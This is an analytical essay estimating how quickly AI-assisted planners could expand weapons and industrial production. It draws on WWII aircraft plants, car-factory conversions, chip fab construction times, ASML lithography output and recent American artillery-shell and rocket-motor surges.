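Ilzetzki's totals for the aircraft industry allow a rough estimate of how much output could have grown through better management alone. Between January 1942 and the wartime peak, floor space and hours worked each grew about 2.5-fold, while monthly aircraft output grew 3.5-fold. Labour and floor space account for a factor of 2.5, and higher productivity for the remaining factor of 1.4. Measured by weight, productivity rose about 3.5-fold, though some of that came from a shift to larger aircraft, which take fewer hours per pound.

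If managers in January 1942 had known everything their successors knew in 1944, they could have immediately produced between 1.4 and 3.5 times as much with the same buildings and workers. To reach the wartime peak, they would still have needed 2.5 times as much floor space and labour. This estimate overstates what knowledge alone could have done, because the new methods also required new equipment. However, superintelligent managers might have found methods that nobody used during the war.

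The gain available today could be smaller or larger than the wartime gain, depending on the plant. The wartime gain came largely from replacing handwork with production lines, which most large manufacturers have now used for decades. But before the war an order for fifty aircraft counted as large, and a missile plant that makes a few hundred weapons a year may be more like the aircraft industry of 1939 than like a modern car factory.

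Idle factories and unemployed workers left over from the Depression help to explain the growth in American output in 1940 and 1941. But the economy was close to full employment by the time the United States entered the war, and most of the increase in output came later. It came partly from moving people and materials out of civilian production, which a present-day government could also do if voters or rulers accepted the sacrifice.

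The difference in weapons is more serious. A wartime bomber was complicated, but it contained no microchips, and the government was willing to find its faults in use. Much of the B-29's testing took place in combat. Crews who survived a failure could report it, and the modification centres could correct it on other aircraft. A guided missile may sit in storage for years before anyone fires it, so a state that cut testing short could fill its depots with missiles that share the same undetected fault.

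## Converting civilian factories to military production

American aircraft output took about four years to peak after Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, partly because the government first had to build many of the plants. A state that took over existing factories might avoid some of that wait, because they already have buildings, power and people who can run machines. *AI 2027* depends on this shortcut, since its first robots come from converted car plants.

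### Willow Run

The best-known precedent is Willow Run, near Detroit, where the Ford Motor Company built B-24 bombers. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that Ford was producing a bomber an hour about three years after the government's request. The AI 2027 forecasters think superintelligence could do a similar conversion in one year. Alexander, who worked on the scenario with them, says he is sceptical.

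| Date | Event | Months since the letter of intent |
|---|---|---|
| February 1941 | The Army Air Corps sends Ford a letter of intent | 0 |
| April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 2 |
| September 1942 | The plant completes its first bomber | 19 |
| April 1944 | Output reaches about one bomber per working hour | 38 |

Ford executive Charles Sorensen sketched Willow Run's floor plan in January 1941, according to *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987). Accounts differ on whether output peaked in March or April 1944. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history by The Henry Ford museum, gives 453 bombers in 468 hours for April. Those hours cover only working time, with two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week. Averaged over the whole month, including idle hours, the plant finished a bomber about every 95 minutes.

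Ford took as long to get from its first bomber to a rate of one an hour as it had taken to get from the letter of intent to the first bomber. Tooling caused part of the delay. Aircraft firms shaped aluminium parts with soft metal dies, which they thought were gentler on the material, but Ford used hard steel dies, which proved more precise and lasted longer. However, Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, and each change meant slow and expensive work on the line. The Army Air Corps issued eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, before the plant had finished any aircraft, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*.

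A hypothetical set of dies that costs $1 million and saves $5,000 per aircraft pays for itself after 200 aircraft. If the customer changes the part every 150 aircraft, the dies never pay for themselves, and simpler tools would be the better choice.

The plant also needed workers in a place with few homes. The first public dormitories opened in February 1943, five months after the plant built its first bomber. Employment peaked at 42,506 in June 1943 and was a third lower a year later, just after the record months of production. By then Ford had passed some of the work to other firms, and the plant could build more bombers with fewer workers.

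### What carmakers converted and what they built new

Willow Run was a new building rather than a converted car factory, though Ford contributed engineers, toolmakers, managers and suppliers. Thorpe's *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* shows that several other large war plants run by carmakers were also new. Chrysler's Dodge division ran an engine plant in Chicago with about as much floor space as the country's entire aircraft engine industry had at the start of 1941.

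New plants came too late to supply aircraft in the first year of the war. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history, reports that none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 had produced an aircraft by Pearl Harbor. The aircraft firms' existing factories, many of them recently enlarged, supplied the planes in 1942. Enlarging a plant that already makes the weapon may therefore be quicker than converting a civilian plant or building a new one.

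Carmakers converted many of their own plants. They stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and did not resume until October 1945, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*. Time reported that after six months of war the industry had committed to build three-quarters of the country's aircraft engines and 40 per cent of its tanks. Some of this work went to new plants. Detroit's arms payroll later reached 505,000 workers, slightly more than the car industry's peak of 498,000 in 1941, according to Time.

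Officials did not expect conversion alone to be enough. *Conversion*, a US government publication, estimated that workers and machines that had made $20 billion of goods the previous year could switch to war work. The goal for 1942 was $40 billion of war production, and purpose-built plants would have to supply much of the rest.

### What carries over

*Converting Industry* (War Production Board, 1942) records a February 1942 conference at which officials described early conversions to trade-paper editors. Carmakers made their first tanks largely in their own tool rooms while they rearranged the machines on the main floor. They could also call on 800 to 1,000 firms that normally supplied them with parts. Carmakers already knew mass production but had to work to much finer tolerances, and locomotive makers, who were used to precise heavy work, had to learn mass production. The officials wanted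 the editors to promote conversion, so they had reason to choose successful examples.

Even similar products could need very different amounts of work. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) reports that a connecting rod for the Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac car engine. If every operation took equally long, machines that made 1,000 Cadillac rods a day would make about 270 Allison rods. The plants it describes nevertheless converted with almost no new machine tools. General-purpose lathes and grinders can make many different parts, though more slowly than specialized machines.

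Dies and assembly lines made for one product are of little use for another. Near the end of the war, restarting car production would have required setting up 1,000 miles of conveyors and at least 24,000 machine tools, among other things, according to Time. In the aircraft programme, the jigs, dies, materials and other equipment that manufacturers needed in 1940 cost more than constructing the new plants, according to the official history. Reusing an existing building therefore saves the smaller part of the cost, though it may still save a good deal of time.

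Workers' general skills carry over better than their certificates. Car-body welders needed only three to six weeks to qualify on the stainless steel in aircraft exhausts, and AI coaching might shorten that. Explosives are harder to fit into a civilian plant because safety rules require workers to fill warheads in widely separated buildings, far from homes. A car factory in a city could make missile bodies but would have to send them elsewhere for filling. Its suppliers also might not make the heat-resistant alloys that a jet engine needs.

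Designers can sometimes change the weapon to suit the factory. At the conference, one official described a maker of handbag frames who wanted to produce a device for loading shells into a rapid-fire gun. The existing design was a casting, which needed milling and grinding machines that he did not own, so he redesigned it in pressed steel, which his presses could shape. The new part weighed half as much and worked when the army tested it. A superintelligence could attempt such redesigns for thousands of firms at once, though someone would still have to test each new part.

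### Ventilators and the Osnabrück car plant

The covid-19 pandemic produced a faster conversion than Willow Run. In April 2020, the US government ordered 30,000 ventilators from General Motors and Ventec Life Systems, a small manufacturer, for $489 million. General Motors made them at an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Deliveries began that month, and the firms completed the order about five months after signing the contract.

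Human managers did this without superintelligence, so a few months is a realistic target for some products. But conditions were unusually good because Ventec already had a working design, regulators relaxed their rules for ventilators, and the product was small, contained no explosives and cost about $16,000. Assembling the electronics for a small drone is a similar job, but a cruise missile has an engine, a warhead and a seeker, each with its own suppliers and tests.

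Volkswagen's plant in Osnabrück, Germany, is a much slower example. According to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Volkswagen Osnabrück* (2026), the company announced in 2024 that it was looking for a new use for the plant and took the first step in September 2026, when it agreed with the state of Lower Saxony and the investor Aurelius Capital on a possible sale. Evertiq's *Volkswagen's Osnabrück plant to be converted into defence manufacturing hub* (2026) reports that car production will end in summer 2027 and the site will then move gradually into defence work. Singsit's *Volkswagen Osnabrück site set for redevelopment into air defence hub* (2026) describes the planned work as air defence.

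About three years will have passed before the plant is free, and it will have made no weapons by then. Most of that time went on finding a buyer and finishing a car programme, steps that a government could skip in an emergency. The case is therefore better evidence of how slowly conversion goes in peacetime than of how long the physical work takes.

### Whether AI could manage conversion much faster

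In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that superintelligences would learn to operate robots very quickly, but that producing enough robots would be more of a bottleneck. As in *AI 2027*, his answer was to convert car factories and have AI direct human workers. He added that the workers would need no construction experience.

Wartime records support part of this argument. By the end of 1942 the United States had, or would soon have, enough aircraft factory space to meet its goals. Deliveries still fell behind schedule, which the official history attributes to problems including poor management and shortages of labour and materials. In December 1942, four new bomber plants were running at a fifth of their capacity or less because they were just starting up, and better managers might have brought them to full production sooner.

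American planners also lacked good information. Before the war, the armed services surveyed about 20,000 industrial plants and earmarked roughly half for particular munitions. Detailed surveys were often out of date by the time they were finished, and the plans assumed far less production than the war required. AI could keep such a survey current for every machine shop in the country. But a survey can't prove that a firm can make an unfamiliar part, so the War Department wanted "educational orders", small contracts that let a firm practise before a war. A state that expects to need rapid conversion could place such orders now.

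The wartime proposal closest to an AI planner came from the union leader Walter Reuther. In December 1940, he argued that the car industry used only half its capacity over a year and could make aircraft with the rest (*Speeches; Aircraft Production*, 1940). His plan for 500 planes a day would have run the industry as a single firm and assigned work to each plant. Curtiss (1941), a socialist critic of the carmakers, quotes a trade journal's report that the plan had failed because of those features. In March 1942, Reuther and the president of General Motors were still arguing over whether the industry had converted as fast as it could (*Debate; Reuther Plan*, 1942). Nobody tried the plan, so its failure to win support is no evidence that central management would have been slow.

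Willow Run's timetable gives a rough idea of how much time better management could save. If AI managers had prevented every mistake, so that the plant reached its full rate on the day it completed its first bomber, the project would still have taken 19 months. To finish in a year, they would also have had to cut the time to construct the building, make the tools and assemble the first aircraft by more than a third. If they had instead cut that stage by a quarter and shortened the climb to full output to six months, the project would have taken about 20 months, roughly half the time it actually took.

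Using an existing building would reduce the total further, but it is unclear from the records by how much, because Ford made its tools while the plant was being built. Robots could then help if they made dies and jigs faster than human toolmakers. Converted factories can also build the machines that make tools. During the American buildup, the government asked Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors, to build 100 giant metal-planing machines because their usual manufacturer could not make enough. Workers who would normally have made car dies assembled the machines.

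### Reusing capital in a whole economy and for one weapon

In Binder's transition model of a whole economy, reusing existing capital brings the first doubling of energy output forward by a few months at most. This holds even if the planner can dismantle buildings and machines and recover an unrealistically large share of their value.

Most capital already makes things that people need, and Binder assumes that living standards cannot fall. Much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories. He also tried letting households postpone purchases of durable goods, but these make up less than 2 per cent of consumption, and the effect was negligible.

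Converted civilian capacity that is too small to affect the country's energy supply could still be more than enough to produce a single type of weapon, such as a cruise missile. American households spend about $20 trillion a year, and 1 per cent of that is $200 billion. Buying 8,000 cruise missiles a year at the Air Force's target price of $218,000 each would cost about $1.7 billion. A wartime government could also free more capacity by letting living standards fall, as the United States did when it stopped making civilian cars during the Second World War.

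The comparison in dollars doesn't show whether civilian factories have the kind of capacity the military needs. If a missile programme is short of machining capacity or assembly space and a nearby car plant has both, conversion could save a year or more. If the programme is short of propellant and no civilian plant makes anything similar, taking over car factories would save no time.

### Which countries have the most to convert

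*Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* projects that by 2030 China will have 45 per cent of the world's manufacturing and the United States 11 per cent. If those shares reflected convertible capacity, the United States would have to convert about a fifth of its industry to match China converting a twentieth. The shares are only a rough guide, because they also cover goods such as food and clothing. But China also has a large lead in more relevant industries. For example, it builds about three times as many vehicles as the United States.

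A country does not need a large industrial base to make simple weapons. The same article puts American capacity at 20,000 to 30,000 drones a year, while Ukraine, with a much smaller economy, said it could make three million. Most of Ukraine's drones are cheap models that small workshops can assemble from commercial parts. Many of those parts are Chinese, so Ukraine's output depends partly on other countries' factories.

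An AI planner would also need to know what each factory can make. Many small American manufacturers have not connected their production systems to the internet, and one machine shop often can't use another's design files. China is building what it calls the Industrial Internet, which is meant to track goods through supply chains in real time. If the project works, a Chinese planner could start assigning work before an American one had found out what equipment machine shops have.

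## How long chip fabs, battery plants and grid equipment take to build

A state that can't convert an existing factory to make what it needs has to build one. Binder's later growth rates depend on builders everywhere matching the fastest construction times on record. People achieved those times without superintelligence, so the times are a baseline for judging what superintelligence might add.

A new plant goes through four stages. The owner obtains permits and settles the design, builders put up the structure, suppliers deliver and install the machines, and the staff raise output to the planned level. Published figures often cover only one or two of these stages, so if two plants have the same "construction time", one may still have taken a year longer to start production.

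### Chip plants in four regions

Build times for computer chip plants, known as fabs, are among the best documented. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives figures from Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs. VerWey (2021) measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production at about 635 new fabs between 1990 and 2020 in *No Permits, No Fabs*. Times in the table are in months.

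| Region | Before construction (Exyte) | Construction (Exyte) | Total (Exyte) | Construction start to production, 1990–2020 (VerWey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | 23 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 | 26 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 21 |

VerWey's regions are slightly broader. His American figure, for instance, covers all of the Americas. Japan was the fastest in his data, at 19 months.

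Accounts differ on where Exyte's totals end. According to Semiconductor Digest's report of a talk by Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz, they run until a fab can start making wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* says that the 19 months in Taiwan end at handover, when the builder passes the plant to its owner. VerWey's data fit the second account better. Taiwanese fabs of the 2010s took 21 months from the start of construction to production, eight months longer than Exyte's figure for construction alone. Those eight months are a rough guide to how long it takes to install the machines and start production.

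The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expects a similar interval at its second fab in Arizona. The machines were due to start moving in during the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*), and TSMC aims for volume production in the second half of 2027 (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*). That is between 7 and 14 months after the machines start moving in. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and was still increasing that fab's output in July 2026.

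### Why American fabs take twice as long

A fab takes 19 months longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan, according to Exyte's figures. Eight of those months come before construction begins and eleven during it. Faster permits could therefore close at most about two-fifths of the gap, and probably less, because those eight months also include design work. Blaschitz says Taiwanese drawings leave out half the detail Western builders need, because the crews there build fabs all the time.

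Waiving federal rules would remove only part of the permit delay. Congress has already exempted some fabs from federal environmental assessments. But state and local governments grant most environmental permits, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues less than 5 per cent of them, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*.

The eleven months lost during construction have more to do with crews. Taiwanese builders work around the clock, unlike American and European builders. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 200 hours per worker per month, 35 million hours would take about 7,300 workers over 24 months or 13,500 over 13 months. To match Taiwan's pace, an American builder would have to find nearly twice as many people. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that few American builders have the necessary experience, because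 the country went more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction.

VerWey's figures also suggest that experience speeds up construction. The average American fab took 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. China built 95 fabs in the 2010s and took an average of 675 days for each, down from 747 in the previous decade. Fabs became more complicated, but the Taiwanese average rose by only 32 days between the 1990s and the 2010s, so complexity probably explains little of the American slowdown. VerWey's data leave out expansions of existing fabs, which the leading firms often prefer to new sites.

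Money seems to have more effect on when firms build than on how fast they build. Construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but machines account for over 80 per cent of a fab's cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so the whole fab costs only about 20 per cent more. That difference would hardly matter to a government in an arms race, but a private firm may wait for a subsidy. TrendForce blamed missing subsidies for a delay at Samsung's plant in Texas.

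Good suppliers also help, and Blaschitz gives much of the credit to Taiwan's suppliers. Nobody has measured how much of the eleven months is due to suppliers, how much to experience and how much to night shifts.

AI that brought American builders up to Taiwanese speed would save 19 months on each fab. That is a large gain, but it would not give the United States an advantage over a rival that already builds that fast. China's average of 675 days per fab in the 2010s was close to Taiwan's 642.

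### What the fastest records count

Tesla is usually said to have built its Shanghai car plant in 168 working days, from permits to completion, which is nearly eight months at five working days a week. It broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December. Tesla was copying a production line for a car it already made in California, which saved much of the design and testing that a new weapon would need.

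Elon Musk's AI company xAI says it built its first data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days. It put the computers in a disused appliance factory and ran many of them on mobile gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. The 122 days don't include the time it took to build the factory.

The table lists these records alongside some slower projects. The figures for lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, come from an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States.

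| Project or product | Time | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla car plant, Shanghai | about 8 months | Permits to finished plant | Tesla |
| Tesla car plant, Shanghai | just under 12 months | Groundbreaking to first cars | Tesla |
| xAI data centre, Memphis | 4 months | Fitting out an existing building | xAI |
| Siltronic silicon-wafer plant | 18 months | Work up to the arrival of equipment | Exyte |
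| Advanced lithography machine | 4 to 5 months | Assembly | Samsung engineer |
| Advanced lithography machine | 12 to 18 months | Order to delivery | Samsung engineer |
| Large power transformer | 3 months | Fabrication | Binder |
| Large power transformer | several years | Order to delivery | Binder |
| Large gas turbine | several years | Order to delivery | Binder |

### Whether a long queue means slow production

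A transformer takes about three months to make, but a new customer may wait several years for one. Binder counts only the three months in his growth models, because he attributes the rest of the wait to the queue.

Suppose a transformer maker delivers 100 units a year and has 300 orders waiting, so a new customer waits three years. If the maker doubles its output by opening a second factory after 18 months, that customer waits 27 months, only nine months less. If new orders keep arriving at 100 a year, the backlog disappears after four and a half years. Binder's assumption would be right from then on, but a two-year buildup would already have ended.

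The backlog may also be evidence that capacity is hard to expand. A firm with three years of orders has good reason to add capacity, and if it could do so in three months, the backlog should shrink quickly. Binder could reply that suppliers choose not to expand. Turbine makers, for example, have been wary of expanding since a boom in American orders collapsed in the early 2000s. A government could remove that fear by guaranteeing purchases, in which case the backlog would be weak evidence of how fast the industry could grow.

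We can separate the two explanations by looking at ASML, a Dutch supplier with firm orders, high profits and a clear wish to expand. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips and which can cost $300 million each.

### How fast ASML can expand

The table shows ASML's output of standard EUV machines. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, and the later ones follow from the plans ASML (2026) published with its July results.

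| Year | Standard EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | Sold |
| 2025 | 44 | Sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | Expected |
| 2027 | about 85 | Planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | Under study |

ASML also sold two of its newer High NA machines, which print finer patterns, in 2024 and four in 2025.

ASML's production plans have been rising. In April 2026 the company expected to ship 60 standard EUV machines that year and to have capacity for 80 in 2027, according to SemiWiki. In July its chief executive said in a video interview (ASML, 2026) that it had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. In October ASML said its planned capacity for both years would still fall short of demand and that it was looking for ways to expand further, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

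ASML has little reason to hold back output, since customers are committing themselves years ahead and its gross margin is above 50 per cent. The shortage therefore probably reflects how fast ASML and its suppliers can grow. Output is set to rise by nearly half in 2026, and if ASML carries out the expansion it is studying for 2028, output will have grown 2.5-fold in three years. That is a doubling about every 2.3 years under human management, much faster than a backlog of several years might suggest but less than half as fast as the one-year doubling in *AI 2027*.

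ASML told investors in July that it could carry out all its current expansion plans in its existing clean rooms, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Suppliers are a bigger difficulty, and ASML has been working closely with Zeiss, a key German supplier, to raise output. AI could help with scheduling and fault-finding across hundreds of suppliers, but each would still have to make more parts.

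This only partly supports Binder. Assembly takes four to five months and the lead time is 12 to 18 months, so most of a customer's wait is not assembly. But some of the rest is time suppliers spend making parts, which a better place in ASML's queue would not shorten. Turbine and transformer makers may be freer to expand than ASML because their products are less exacting, or they may depend on a few slow suppliers of their own, and ASML's record doesn't show which.

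Increasing the production of lithography machines also takes time to affect chip output. If the world's fabs had 300 EUV machines and received 65 more in a year, their stock would grow by 22 per cent. If ASML doubled its output overnight, the stock would grow by 43 per cent. Doubling production of the machines is therefore not enough to double chip output in a year.

Improvements to machines already in use can work sooner. ASML says many of its upgrades are mainly software and raise a machine's output immediately, with little downtime. Here design does substitute for capital, which suggests that better engineering could increase chip output before any new fab opens, though each upgrade helps only if the fab's other machines can handle the extra wafers.

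### The Samsung engineer's forecast

The Samsung engineer estimates that AI that did all the office work people do on computers, at ten times human speed, would raise the growth rate of chip output by only 20 to 30 per cent over the next two to three years. World chip capacity would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year instead of 7 per cent, and capacity for the most advanced chips by 16.8 to 18.2 per cent instead of 14 per cent. After three years, capacity for the most advanced chips would be 8 to 11 per cent higher than without the AI.

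His first reason is equipment. Even if ASML's designers worked faster, its suppliers would take just as long to grind optics and assemble parts. His post gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The company's reports support the yearly figure.

His second reason is yield, the share of chips that work. A wafer goes through thousands of process steps, and a small change at one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Engineers have to run real wafers, find the failures, adjust the process and try again. AI could analyse the failures much faster, but one run can take months, and some faults appear only at full production volume. Fabs making the most advanced chips have usually needed one to two years of these repeated runs.

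Binder is more optimistic about the same step. He puts the processing time for an advanced wafer at 90 days and assumes that AI could cut it by two-thirds. That could happen only if wafers spend most of the 90 days waiting between machines, or if engineers find much faster processes.

The engineer lists the time concrete takes to harden and the length of trial runs among the other physical limits. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength, and trial runs must last weeks or months to reveal slow faults. He doubts that humanoid robots would change his forecast much, because specialised machines already move and process the wafers in an advanced fab and people mainly do repairs and maintenance. He also thinks schools and employers could train more technicians fairly quickly, especially with AI teachers.

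He is 70 to 80 per cent confident in his account of the bottlenecks, which draws on more than three years of building AI for fabs. He is much less sure what advanced AI could do, and calls the 20 to 30 per cent figure a guess based on his experience and reading rather than on a model.

His reasons are more convincing than the number he gives. ASML's planned 2.5-fold increase is less than the growth he says would change his mind, but it shows that heavy demand alone can speed up production of the machine he regards as the main constraint. His argument about robots is also more about running a fab than building one. Construction takes thirty to forty million hours of work, so robots would have plenty to do, and extra workers could shorten it even if they added nothing to the finished plant's output. He also assumes AI that amounts to fast office workers, while superintelligence might find a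 way to make good chips with fewer process steps or less exacting machines.

### Whether a chip shortage would slow everything else

Commenters on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a similar worry. One had thought that doubling advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital each year, but on balance he did not expect it to prevent fairly rapid growth.

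Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of an automated economy's capital to limit its growth, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He distinguished this case from growth that starts with today's factories. He also admitted that he had not studied chips in detail, so one of his larger sectors might hide a bottleneck. The commenter still doubted that enormous spending could make up for long lead times in such a complicated industry, and suggested that chips might limit growth after several doublings, if not at the first.

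How soon that happens depends on how much computing each robot worker needs. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers, so replacing a million workers would take about 62,000 chips. If each robot worker needed a hundred times as much computing, which is within the range Binder considers plausible, replacing a million workers would take about 6 million chips, and robots would compete with every other use of AI for chips from a few fabs.

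Another reply in the thread said that production of EUV machines might be hard to increase quickly, but that production of older kinds of chip, which most military electronics use, would be much easier to expand. ASML's plans only weakly support this claim. The company expects to ship about 130 immersion lithography machines, which print coarser patterns than EUV, in 2026, and it plans to add 30 per cent in 2027, the same rate as for EUV. But a government would not have to wait for new machines, because fabs already make older chips in huge numbers for cars and appliances. It could divert some of these to missiles if the chips passed military tests or designers could adapt the missiles to use them.

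## Munitions surges since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to several surges, or attempts to raise munitions output well above its peacetime rate. These surges serve as rough natural experiments. Governments supplied money and wanted results quickly, so the remaining delays help show what else limits how fast output can grow.

### American artillery shells

The 155 mm artillery shell, a steel case full of explosive, is one of the simplest munitions an army buys. American plants made about 14,000 a month when the war in Ukraine began. The US Army aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025, and the Polish defence magazine Altair puts the investment at $4.5 billion. The Department of War Inspector General found in *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) that output had reached 36,000 a month by March 2026,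 according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). An Army spokesperson had earlier claimed 40,000, in Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

From the invasion to March 2026, shell output doubled about every three years. To meet the target, it needed to double about every 15 months. Altman (2026) reports in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* that American stocks have shrunk by more than 3.6 million shells since the war began. At the March production rate, replacing them would take more than eight years, even if nobody fired another shell.

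Shell production starts at a metal-parts plant. Workers cut steel bars into short blocks called billets, heat them to about 1,800 °F (980 °C) and forge them into hollow tubes in large presses. Other machines squeeze one end of each tube into a point. A furnace hardens the steel, and machinists finish the surface and fit a soft metal band that grips the grooves inside the gun barrel. Inspectors check the shells at every stage, according to the U.S. Army's *Scranton Army Ammunition Plant Manufactures and Ships Large-Caliber Ammunition Metal Parts*.

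A second plant melts the explosive, pours it into the case and cools it slowly to prevent cavities, which could make the shell explode inside the gun. Workers then X-ray the shells and pack them. Fuzes and the propellant charges that fire the shell come from other plants.

The table gives monthly figures from Breaking Defense's account of the inspectors' findings.

| Plant or stage | Planned | March 2026 |
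|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas (metal parts) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania (metal parts) | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Ontario (metal parts) | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania (metal parts) | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| All metal parts | 101,000 | 46,000 |
| Finished shells | 100,000 | 36,000 |

The inspectors called metal parts the limiting factor in reaching the production goal, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). But output of finished shells was about 10,000 a month lower than output of metal parts. Some of the unfilled metal parts may have been in transit, or the filling plants may have been short of capacity too.

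The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, Altman reports, but its targets for metal parts are lower. It now wants 20,000 a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other firms by December 2028. Even if every plant met its target, there would be metal parts for only 91,000 shells a month until those other firms started production, leaving about a third of the filling capacity idle. An AI planner with authority over both stages could avoid such a mismatch.

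### Why the Texas plant made nothing

General Dynamics, which runs the Mesquite plant, proposed buying a production line from Repkon, a Turkish firm, instead of copying the method it already used at Scranton, according to a ProPublica investigation. Repkon's process adds a step called flow-forming, in which a machine spins the hot-forged metal and rolls it out. Repkon had a line available, so the Army expected to start production sooner than if it waited for new equipment.

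Repkon had designed that line for the M107, an older shell made from a different steel. The Army wanted the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. Staff from the Army and General Dynamics visited Turkey but never saw a complete line running, and Repkon wouldn't let them inspect its customers' lines. Starting in November 2022, the Army ordered three lines before anyone had shown that one could make the M795.

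The plant opened in May 2024. Former workers told ProPublica that the presses misshaped nearly every shell, the flow-forming machines often cracked the steel, and robot arms caught fire or swung into other equipment. The Army halted work on two of the lines in August 2025 and says it has spent $533 million. General Dynamics says ProPublica's reporting mischaracterises what happened. The company is replacing Repkon's machinery and investing $200 million of its own money, according to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites.

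In effect, the Army tried to substitute engineering for capital by adapting machines it could get quickly. Superintelligent engineers might have worked out that the presses would fail, or found a way to make them succeed. They would still have needed data on how those machines handled the newer steel, which nobody had. The Army might have obtained some within weeks by sending a batch of the right billets to Turkey. The Army told ProPublica that formal testing had to wait until all the machinery was in place, but it could have installed one line before buying the other two.

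The German arms company Rheinmetall built a new plant at Unterlüß, in Lower Saxony, where it already made ammunition. It broke ground in February 2024 and opened the plant in August 2025, with plans to make 350,000 shells a year by 2027. That is about 29,000 a month, almost the same as the plan for Mesquite. Both plants opened within 18 months, counting from groundbreaking at Unterlüß and from the first contract at Mesquite, so a quick opening does not guarantee output. Rheinmetall has better prospects because it has long experience making shells, though its figure for 2027 is a company plan.

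Mesquite is an extreme case, but it is not the only American ammunition project to fall far behind schedule. The maker of a new 120 mm tank shell delivered 1.5 per cent of the rounds it owed between 2021 and 2026, according to *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026).

### Rocket motors and explosives

Most missiles need a solid rocket motor, which is a case packed with rubbery propellant. The propellant's main ingredients are ammonium perchlorate (a salt that supplies oxygen), aluminium powder and a liquid rubber that holds them together. Workers line the case with insulation. They mix the propellant by remote control, in batches that take hours, and pour it into the case around a removable core, usually under vacuum to keep out air bubbles. The motor then cures in an oven, commonly for about a week. Once it has cooled, workers pull out the core, X-ray the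 propellant for cracks, and attach the nozzle and igniter. Testers fire sample motors to check that production stays consistent.

Curing takes a fixed time, but that doesn't cap output:

motors per year = places in the ovens × 365 ÷ days each motor occupies a place.

A plant with 40 oven places and a ten-day curing cycle can cure 1,460 motors a year. Adding another 40 places would double that, and so would a propellant that cured in half the time. The faster propellant would avoid the need for more ovens, but it would have to be tested, including for how it ages in storage. Curing time slows development more than production. Trying ten recipes one after another takes at least 100 days in the oven, although a team that cast all ten at once could have the motors ready in ten days.

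The supply of ingredients is often harder to expand than oven capacity, because so few plants make them. For more than two decades, a single company supplied almost all the ammonium perchlorate in American rockets. One Army plant in Tennessee makes the military's RDX, an explosive used in many warheads, and another in Virginia makes the nitrocellulose in gun propellant. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s, and the Army did not order a new plant until November 2024. It planned to finish the plant in 2028.

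Substitution can partly relieve such shortages. The Army has approved another explosive, IMX-101, for the M795 shell, so a lack of TNT need not stop production. But IMX-101 is made at the same Tennessee plant as the RDX.

Explosives plants also need a lot of land. Safety rules set the distance between buildings roughly in proportion to the cube root of the weight of explosive inside. A building with eight times as much explosive needs about twice the distance around it, and so about four times the land. Larger buildings therefore need less land per tonne of explosive, but one accident destroys more of a country's supply. In 1988 explosions wrecked a plant near Henderson, Nevada, one of only two in the United States that made ammonium perchlorate. If robots replaced the workers, planners could put some buildings closer together, because it takes more distance to protect people than to stop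 one explosion from setting off another. They would still have to keep the buildings far enough from neighbours to protect them.

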